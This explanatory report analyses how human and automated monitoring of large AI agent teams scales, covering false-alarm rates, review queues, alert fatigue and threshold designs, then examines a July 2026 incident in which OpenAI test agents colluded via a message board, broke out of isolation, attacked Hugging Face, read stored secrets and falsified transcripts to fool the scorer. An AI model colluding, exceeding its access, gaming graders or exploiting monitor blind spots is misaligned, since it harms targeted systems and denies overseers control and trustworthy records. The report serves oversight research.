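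Axelsson then applied this to intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. A detector that catches all 20 of those records and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless ones raises 20 true alerts and 10 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts are true. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 1,000 false alerts, and only 2 percent of its alerts are true.

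The catch rate has much less influence on the share of alerts that are true. At the stricter false alarm rate, lowering the catch rate from 100 to 70 percent only reduces that share from 67 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are what limits an intrusion detector, and he doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. He had to assume his figures for the network because hardly anyone had measured how often intrusions occurred. He also expected the problem to get worse as faster computers produced more records without a matching increase in intrusions. The same problem arises when an agent team grows but the coalition within it stays small.

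The next table shows the calculation for 100 agents, using the 83 percent catch rate and 0.4 percent false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its auto mode classifier.

| | One day with an attempt | 100 days with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Telling items | 20 | 20 |
| True alerts | about 17 | about 17 |
| False alerts | about 400 | about 40,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 4% | 0.04% |

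An auditor who reads all these alerts would find one true alert in about 2,400. Axelsson believed that a security officer who sees so few true alerts soon learns to ignore all alerts, even with enough time to investigate each one.

Checking alerts can be worthwhile even when few of them are true. At ten minutes per alert, checking 50 alerts a day for 100 days takes about 830 hours. If there is one attempt in that time, the chance to catch it may justify those hours when the agents could do serious damage.

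### Fifty alerts a day

To see how the threshold affects the catch rate, suppose that the scores of harmless and telling items follow normal distributions of the same width, with the average for telling items three standard deviations higher. This monitor has an AUROC of 0.98, which would look excellent in a published test.

For the team of ten, 50 alerts among 10,000 items allow a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. In a normal distribution, 0.5 percent of values lie more than 2.58 standard deviations above the average, so the operator sets the threshold there. Telling items score 3 on average, and 66 percent of them score above the threshold. With more items, the threshold rises.

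| | 10 agents | 100 agents, linear growth | 100 agents, steep growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 530,000 |
| Permitted false alarm rate | 0.5% | 0.05% | about 0.009% |
| Threshold, in standard deviations | 2.58 | 3.29 | 3.73 |
| Catch rate per telling item | 66% | 39% | 23% |
| Detection, 2 independent telling items | 89% | 62% | 41% |
| Detection, 20 independent telling items | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
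| Detection, 20 items with fully correlated misses | 66% | 39% | 23% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every true alert. A tenfold increase in items lowers the catch rate from 66 to 39 percent, whereas with random sampling it cut the chance of catching a single telling item from 8 to 0.8 percent. Checking every item by machine and escalating only those above a threshold is therefore a much better use of limited human time, if the operator can pay for the machine checks.

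With 20 telling items and a catch rate of 39 percent, detection is nearly certain if the monitor's misses are independent, but the chance of detection is only 39 percent if the monitor either catches every item or misses every item. If half of the variation in the items' scores comes from something they share, such as the coalition's writing style, the chance is about 90 percent.

The operator can set the threshold by checking the log of a few ordinary days for the score that about 50 items a day exceed. The catch rate depends on the assumed score distributions. If the harmless scores vary 20 percent more than the telling ones, the catch rates of 66, 39 and 23 percent fall to 46, 17 and 7 percent. The high average score of telling items doesn't help much when a few unusual but harmless items score just as high. For this reason, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* criticises the AUROC, which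 averages over many thresholds that no operator would use.

Keeping the catch rate at 66 percent for 100 agents would require reviewing 500 alerts a day, which would take ten times as many auditors. A monitor that separates the averages by 3.7 standard deviations instead of 3 would achieve the same catch rate without the extra review, though it is uncertain whether developers can build one.

### Queues and late alerts

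An auditor who can read 50 alerts a day should receive fewer than 50 on average. Alerts arrive irregularly and some take longer to read than others, so a queue forms during busy periods. If the average number of alerts equals the auditor's capacity, the auditor has no spare time to clear the queue, and over the weeks it grows without limit.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models human review of AI work in this way. The load ρ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, multiplied by the time each takes and divided by the reviewers' available hours. For one auditor, with random arrivals and review times that follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before review is

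ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time.

Delay climbs steeply as the auditor approaches full load because the denominator approaches zero. The table assumes 100 agents, ten minutes per alert and an auditor who is on duty whenever alerts arrive.

| Alerts per day | Load | Average wait | Catch rate per telling item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 10 minutes | 32% |
| 40 | 80% | 40 minutes | 36% |
| 45 | 90% | 90 minutes | 37% |
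| 49.5 | 99% | 16.5 hours | 38% |
| 50 | 100% | no limit | 39% |

Accepting 40 alerts a day instead of 50 lowers the catch rate by only three percentage points and keeps the average wait to 40 minutes. The last few alerts are not worth accepting because they have the lowest scores and cause most of the delay.

Long investigations lengthen the wait for review even when the average review time stays the same. Suppose nine alerts in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes 55, because the auditor has to compare several transcripts. The average is still ten minutes, but at 90 percent load the wait rises from 90 minutes to nearly two and a half hours. Suspected collusion probably produces many of these long reviews.

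Sharing a queue shortens waits. At 90 percent load, an alert waits about seven minutes on average when ten auditors share a queue, compared with 90 minutes when one auditor works alone. A firm that adds auditors in proportion to its agents will therefore respond faster as it grows, as long as every auditor can handle every alert.

A late alert loses much of its value when agents act in minutes. In 90 minutes, a team of 100 produces about 6,250 more items, and many of them may build on the suspicious one. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the reversibility window, the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer than the window, sending the alert to a person has no practical effect. The operator then has to add staff, escalate less or block that kind of action. SARC also requires the system to refuse an action by default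 if nobody can review it in time.

Refusing an action by default prevents the damage, but every false alarm then causes lost work. Default refusal makes sense for payments and deletions, where the auditor may have only seconds to prevent harm. For a change to code under version control, the auditor can have days, and so can review the alert in the morning. An alert that comes too late to prevent harm may still help the auditor identify the coalition and find what else it did.

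Nights and weekends add further delay. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security team of an American supercomputing centre. In a November 2021 break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the attacker got in, but an analyst didn't cut the machine off until 7:11. Among the attacks with known times, more began outside working hours than during them. Staff discovered most of them during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m., even though the centre had staff on duty around the clock. Agents work through the night, so a team with only a daytime auditor can run for 16 hours without review.

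### How people handle a stream of alerts

Yang and colleagues also measured how many alerts a real security centre receives. The centre had nine security staff, and its network monitoring tool produced 115.6 million alerts in about four years. From late 2020, software automatically blocked the sources of some alerts, but nearly 13,800 of the roughly 25,000 alerts a day still remained. If each took ten minutes, the centre would have needed about 275 people to read them.

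In the later period, 0.01 percent of alerts came from successful attacks and 27 percent from failed attempts, while the researchers could not explain 24 percent. Almost half were benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues cite *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), whose interviews with 20 security staff suggest that benign triggers make up most of what analysts call false positives. Better detection alone would not remove benign triggers. In an agent team, quick mutual approvals between two workers could also be one.

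Despite their volume, the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The study covers one centre with an unusually open network. It excluded alerts from other tools, so the true number of alerts was higher.

Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent. The settings also differed in that the second was obviously an experiment, but one would expect people to take more care with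 what they believe are real patients.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching images. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold of evidence for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller.

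An auditor of agent alerts will see an even smaller share of true cases than the radiologists did. In the running example, with 100 agents, 50 alerts a day and one attempt every 100 days, about one alert in 650 is true, compared with one case in 100 for the radiologists. Reading messages differs from searching images, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. If the auditor misses 30 percent of true alerts, the chance of catching a single telling item drops from 39 to 27 percent.

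Operators can plant known cases among those sent for human review. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for the letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of displays. When the researchers added displays with known Ts and told the students afterwards where the T was, or inserted a block of such displays halfway through, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and helped mainly with real targets that looked like them. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

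*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planted errors for agent oversight too, to measure what reviewers miss. If five of the 50 daily alerts were staged, the monitor's catch rate for real items would drop from 39 to 37 percent, because only 45 alerts would be left for them. If the staged alerts also raised the auditor's recognition rate from 70 to 88 percent, the difference between the two mammography settings, the overall chance of catching a telling item would rise from 27 to 33 percent. That improvement in recognition is a hopeful guess, and the staged alerts would have to resemble collusion that nobody has seen yet.

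Attention also fades within a session. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, a trained and motivated analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes, the time it takes to review two alerts in the running example. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused dangerous commands less often as the session went on.

More alerts can therefore lower the chance of a catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires and finds that safety rises at first as the system escalates more, then falls. In the running example, suppose the auditor recognises 90 percent of true alerts on a day with 25 alerts, 80 percent with 50, 60 percent with 100 and 20 percent with 200. Across those four alert levels, the monitor's catch rate for a single telling item in the team of 100 rises from 32 to 39, 46 and 55 percent. Multiplying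 the two rates gives overall chances of 28, 31, 28 and 11 percent. The best number of alerts depends on how quickly real auditors tire, which an operator would have to measure with staged alerts.

### What happened to code review at one company

Software firms have already had a sudden rise in AI-produced work that people are supposed to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged.

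In April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

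Multiplying these shares by the volume shows that the number of pull requests that received a written human comment grew by roughly two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, so careful reviewing per person hardly increased. The number approved without comment roughly doubled, and these quick approvals accounted for much of the growth.

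He et al. also found that, after the order to double output, pull requests marked as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. A queueing model would predict this, although AI-written changes may also have been harder to review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed, a measure of quality, declined slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be reversals of earlier changes. This could mean that automated review caught the problems, or that much of the human review was unnecessary. But reversals reflect only problems that someone notices, and a coalition's change may work exactly as described. The company also used AI unusually heavily, and its developers chose when to adopt it, so other firms may see different results.

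Public software projects show a similar shift towards machine review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments. Maintainers may have read some changes without commenting, so the share that nobody looked at could be below 61 percent.

### Four threshold designs

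The simplest design sends every item above a fixed score to the auditors. As the team grows, the design's nominal catch rate stays the same, but the number of alerts rises. If the team grows from 100 to 200 agents and its items double too, auditors with time for 50 alerts a day receive 100. After ten working days, the backlog is 500 alerts. By Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to human review of AI output, the wait equals the backlog divided by the rate of review, so a new alert would wait ten working days. If the auditors instead read a random half of the alerts, they see only about 19 percent of telling items.

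A fixed daily quota sends auditors the 50 highest-scoring items, whatever their scores. When the team doubles, the threshold rises and the catch rate falls from 39 to 32 percent. If the auditors read the same number of alerts but skipped some at random instead of skipping the least suspicious, the catch rate would be 19 percent. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that if demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, the share of cases that people review must fall towards zero to keep the backlog bounded. A quota can also miss a telling item on an unusual day, such as when a database migration produces 60 odd but harmless items that push it out of the top 50.

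Severity tiers give each kind of item its own quota. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 daily items are payments, and the operator reserves 25 alerts for them and 25 for everything else. The catch rate is then 78 percent for payments but drops to 32 percent for other items. When the team doubles, the rates fall to 69 and 26 percent. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that firms should set monitoring by the risk of each deployment, rather than by their engineering budgets, as they tend to do today. Tiers protect the items where a miss would do the most harm, but are less useful against plans that agents make in ordinary messages long before any payment.

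All these designs judge one item at a time. A sequential test instead adds up evidence about an agent, a pair or a conversation, and raises an alert when the total is high enough. Rose and colleagues use a running ratio in this way to test for collusion, and the Purdue filter uses a cruder version that flags a run after three suspicious verdicts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explores waiting-time policies, a related compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

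Suppose two workers exchange 20 messages about their plan, and each message scores on average one standard deviation above a harmless one. At the daily quota of 50 for 100 agents, each message has a 1.1 percent chance of raising an alert, so there is about a 20 percent chance that at least one of the 20 does.

For a sequential test, the operator starts each conversation's total at zero and adds x − 0.5 for every message, where x is the message's score in standard deviations above the harmless average. This amount is the logarithm of how many times more likely the score is under collusion than under honesty. On average, a harmless message lowers the total by 0.5 and a message that signals collusion raises it by 0.5. Scores of 1.4, 0.2, 2.1 and 0.9 give running totals of 0.9, 0.6, 2.2 and 2.6.

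The log of the 100 agents contains 5,000 conversations a day, so 50 alerts allow a false alarm rate of 1 percent per conversation. By Ville's inequality, an alert threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6, keeps the rate at or below 1 percent if the model of honest messages is right. The coalition's total crosses this threshold about 92 percent of the time, typically after around ten messages. When the team doubles, the threshold rises only to ln 200, or about 5.3, and detection falls to about 89 percent. The daily quota's detection rate for the same conversation falls from 20 to 12 percent.

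| Design | What the coalition leaves | Detection, 100 agents | Detection, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, auditors read a random half of any excess | One clearly suspicious item | 39% | 19% |
| Fixed daily quota | One clearly suspicious item | 39% | 32% |
| Severity tiers, payments | One clearly suspicious payment | 78% | 69% |
| Severity tiers, everything else | One clearly suspicious item | 32% | 26% |
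| Fixed daily quota | 20 slightly suspicious messages | 20% | 12% |
| Sequential test by conversation | 20 slightly suspicious messages | 92% | 89% |

The supercomputing centre's break-in shows why it helps to add up evidence. The compromised machine set off 1,100 alerts in under four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in four hours. Each alert was routine, but a count per machine would have stood out. Yang and colleagues also warn that merging alerts can destroy evidence. The centre's software combined repeated scans into one summary and dropped the list of targets. The researchers could recover that list only from a separate log, which the centre deleted after two years.

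Sequential tests raise the alarm too late to stop a coalition that needs only one message and a reply. They also treat each message as independent evidence. Two workers discussing passwords for a legitimate reason may write 20 messages that all score slightly high, and the test will count these as strong evidence of collusion. The operator must also choose what to add up. In a running total for a single agent, thousands of harmless items would cancel out the evidence from 20 suspicious ones. Resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero prevents old good behaviour from hiding new misconduct, but it also gives each agent endless chances to cross the threshold by accident. The operator therefore has to limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance that one ever occurs.

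A sensible combination is to reserve some of the 50 alerts for single items with very high scores, some for payments and other irreversible actions, and the rest for conversations where evidence has built up. None of this gives the auditors more time, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When alerts exceed it, the operator has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

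## The July 2026 incident with 1,200 OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to cooperate. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

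On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside investigators published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In the ExploitGym test, each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

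### How much there was to read

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about five days after the board started, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each.

These counts fit linear growth better than quadratic growth. The agents posted 396 messages an hour in the first three hours but 255 an hour in the next three, although the number of agents posting had grown by 43 percent. Over the whole period, they sent about one message or file for every ten possible pairs of agents. The amount each agent might have to read was a bigger problem. By the evening of 9 July, the board's index had reached 14 megabytes, and one agent set up a personal mailbox so that replies would not get lost in it. Another agent had the same idea a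 few hours later, and mailboxes then spread across the board.

One person reading the 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days. Reading them as they arrived would have taken about 15 full-time readers every day. These estimates assume that a program has already reassembled the files, which agents posted in fragments. Reading all 1.2 million entries in the raw record at the same speed would take 10,000 hours. Thirty seconds is optimistic, because METR's investigators found many messages hard to understand without knowing what the sender was working on.

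The transcripts are far longer than the messages, and many contain millions of tokens. At the reading speed assumed for the monitoring tree's summaries, a person would need about 144 hours to read one transcript of three million tokens. Only a model could have read a useful number of them while the agents were still running.

### Warning signs

OpenAI describes several signals in its technical report, the first of them more than six weeks before the attack.

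| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked out the package store | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
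| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. The responders knew that the agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a way into the network.

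After the outage, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and wiped the store, which erased the old board. It resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or see how important the agents' communication was. They had addressed a security hole but not the agents' tendency to look for each other. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

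The last alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. While people investigated during those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

### What random checks could have found

If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board made up 4 percent of them. A random sample of 74 transcripts would then have a 95 percent chance of including at least one participant, because 0.96⁷⁴ is just under 0.05. OpenAI has not released the exact number of agents. The same chance would require 49 transcripts if there were 20,000 agents and 224 if there were 90,000.

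These figures use the board's final size, but an operator has to find the board earlier to prevent an attack. The next table keeps the assumption of 30,000 agents and uses METR's counts.

| Time of the sample | Agents known to have joined | Share of all agents | Chance that 74 random transcripts include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours after the first message | 53 | 0.18% | 12% |
| Six hours after the first message | 76 | 0.25% | 17% |
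| Shortly before the attack | 533 | 1.8% | 73% |
| End of 13 July | about 1,200 | 4% | 95% |

OpenAI started more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the early shares were probably somewhat higher than this. Even so, a single sample on the first evening would probably have missed the board. The main board started more than two days before the attack, which would have left time for several samples.

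A monitor that draws a participant's transcript must also recognise the cooperation in it. If it recognised the cooperation in only one in four participants' transcripts, the sample would have to grow from 74 transcripts to 299. The cooperation may have been fairly easy to recognise in this case, because the agents wrote openly about the board in their reasoning, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" But a monitor that read only part of a long transcript could have missed the part where the agent joined.

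A targeted sample could have been much smaller. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. If the agents were spread evenly over the tasks and 93 percent of participants had one of the unsolved tasks, about 17 percent of the transcripts for those tasks came from participants. A random sample of 17 of those transcripts would then have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from a participant. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join, so an auditor could have narrowed the search further.

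The package store would have been an even better place to look. METR's investigators studied a copy of the part that the agents used as their board. Besides the 1.2 million message entries, it held nearly 19 million others. From a sample chosen by a model, the investigators estimate that over 90 percent of these were related to cheating and less than 5 percent came from ordinary use. Two random entries would have given an auditor about a 99 percent chance of seeing something suspicious. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, so the share may have been lower before the attack. Still, the difference between two entries and 74 long transcripts suggests that choosing the right record to sample can matter more than the size of the sample.

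Some transcripts were also much more informative than others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Counting assignments per sender would have identified this agent, if anyone had known that the board existed.

### Budget, coverage or response

A lack of money for checks does not explain the failure. METR's investigation used about $400,000 in model credits for roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, checking 74 transcripts would have cost about $23,000. Reading each one once would have cost much less, because METR's figure covers repeated analysis of each transcript. Even $23,000 is probably little compared with the cost of running tens of thousands of agents, many of them for days.

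Coverage was a more serious problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article about a post that OpenAI published on 29 October, reports that these evaluations ran without the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour, which includes deception, unauthorised actions and cheating on tests. The security tools did cover the network, but they checked for signs of intrusion, not for cooperation between agents.

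The agents did not make up for this by reporting each other. METR's sweep of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. In the earlier example of a large coalition, each member had a 5 percent chance of reporting the plan. With no reports from 1,200 agents, the rule of three puts the average chance below 0.25 percent. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, which may explain why nearly all of them made the same choice.

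The response was the most damaging failure, because security staff already had enough information on 27 June to stop the run. More checks would have sent more alerts to people who had let the run continue after learning about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on signals it had. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) counts several missed chances going back to late May. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts more weight on the monitoring, which did not warn the researchers running the test.

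The decision of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses and an alert about network scanning could easily seem like a false alarm. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff handled that month or how many were harmless, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff ignored a rare warning or made a reasonable guess about a common one. But the responders had also found the message board, which should not have existed in a test of separate agents. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

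### Whether OpenAI's safeguards would have caught it

The agents ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI claims that these safeguards would have detected the incident and gives three kinds of evidence.

First, its filters for dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is plausible, and METR also thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the test consists of writing attacks, so the filters would also have flagged agents that were doing what OpenAI had asked. They could have stopped the whole test but not identified which agents were colluding.

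Second, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of OpenAI's programming product cut the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99 percent. This is evidence about prevention, but it doesn't show that a monitor would have noticed the agents that still misbehaved.

The third piece of evidence, which does concern detection, comes from OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a model that checks actions requiring extra permissions. OpenAI ran it on recorded runs from the incident, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Since each run contained several dangerous actions, the reviewer would probably have flagged nearly every such run at least once. But OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless ones.

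The missing false alarm rate matters at this scale. Suppose 30,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, as in the running example, and the reviewer reads one action in 100. At the 0.4 percent false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its own classifier, the reviewer would raise 1,200 false alarms a day. Agents that hack for a legitimate test would probably cause more false alarms than ordinary programmers' agents do.

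OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. In August it claimed that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. It later replayed the recorded activity with the current monitors running, and Diario TI reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after agents first left their isolated environment and over 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

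The replay is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the expanded monitors would catch a new kind of scheme, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded them. An alert 30 hours before the attack would also have given responders less time than the 27 June alert, which came two weeks before it. The later alert would have helped only if they had acted on it.

A case from September is stronger evidence, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most advanced models while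 it improved the isolation. However, one model crossing a clear boundary is easier to spot than two agents quietly agreeing on a plan.

The new system has four layers, and the later ones use more compute:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Probes | Scan the model's activations and flag anything that might be a problem |
| Reviewer | Reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and actions |
| Investigator | Can read the agent's full history and run code to reconstruct the case |
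| Automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person |

The reviewer also receives a random 5 percent of the traffic the probes do not flag, because OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

Sampling 5 percent is more than enough to detect a coalition that communicates as much as the one in July. Suppose the probes had missed all 70,000 messages and files, and the system had sampled them individually. The reviewer would have read about 3,500. Even if it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging each one it read, independently of the others, it would have had a 97 percent chance of raising at least one alert. But if a pair of agents exchanged only two messages, the same sampling rate would catch them about 8 percent of the time, assuming the reviewer flagged 80 percent of the suspicious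 messages it read. Diario TI also describes all the layers as starting from a single agent's activity rather than from a comparison of agents.

OpenAI's changes to its response address the failure of 27 June more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also building tools to stop evaluations by type, and a system that ends them if nobody answers the page.

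The rule will be hard to keep if alerts are frequent. A responder who needs the full 30 minutes for each one can handle at most 48 in 24 hours, and a queue would form well below that rate. OpenAI has not published how many alerts the system raises.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research examined an older version of the system, as it stood on 21 July, and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from it. The article adds that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

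### The investigation as an audit

METR's investigation was itself an audit with a limited budget. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free credits for its models. At the investigation's average cost per transcript, an equally thorough study of 30,000 transcripts would have cost about $9 million.

The investigators' reading time was even scarcer than the credits. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, which is about a quarter of the time needed to read every message and file, or just enough to read one transcript of three million tokens. OpenAI raised the amount the investigators' models could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher rate, models could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in about ten minutes.

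The investigators therefore delegated most of the work to analysis agents, which often managed large nested groups of other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators also had a model search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour. Machine reading had increased tenfold, but the investigators had no more hours to check the findings. For three of the 12 kinds, including large joint projects and team structures, they did not have time to read and use much of the results.

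Some errors went unnoticed for a long time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A reader who saw only the summary would have missed the deception, and losses of this kind accumulate in a monitoring tree.

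The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so the analysts do not qualify as trusted monitors. The investigators noticed no specific case of an analyst lying but are not confident that they would have detected one. A second set of analysts built on another company's model would have been a useful comparison.

Incomplete data limited the first two visits. The investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those, or 20 percent, to an author in their set. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages and traced 25 percent. Allowing for some missed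 matches, it estimated that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. This time the investigators linked 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their data. They conclude that these agents accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since finding one unlinked message in 100 is compatible with nearly 5 percent of the activity coming from other agents. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the data contained only a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

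The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the larger set, that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases they saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification entirely.

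OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding of altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two reports may be describing different kinds of tampering or different logs, but neither resolves the conflict. Auditors should compare agent transcripts with records that the agents can't change, such as network logs from a separate system.

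OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It could remove non-public information from the published text, and the agreed questions did not cover its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions, which concern what the agents did. The investigation did not examine why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June.
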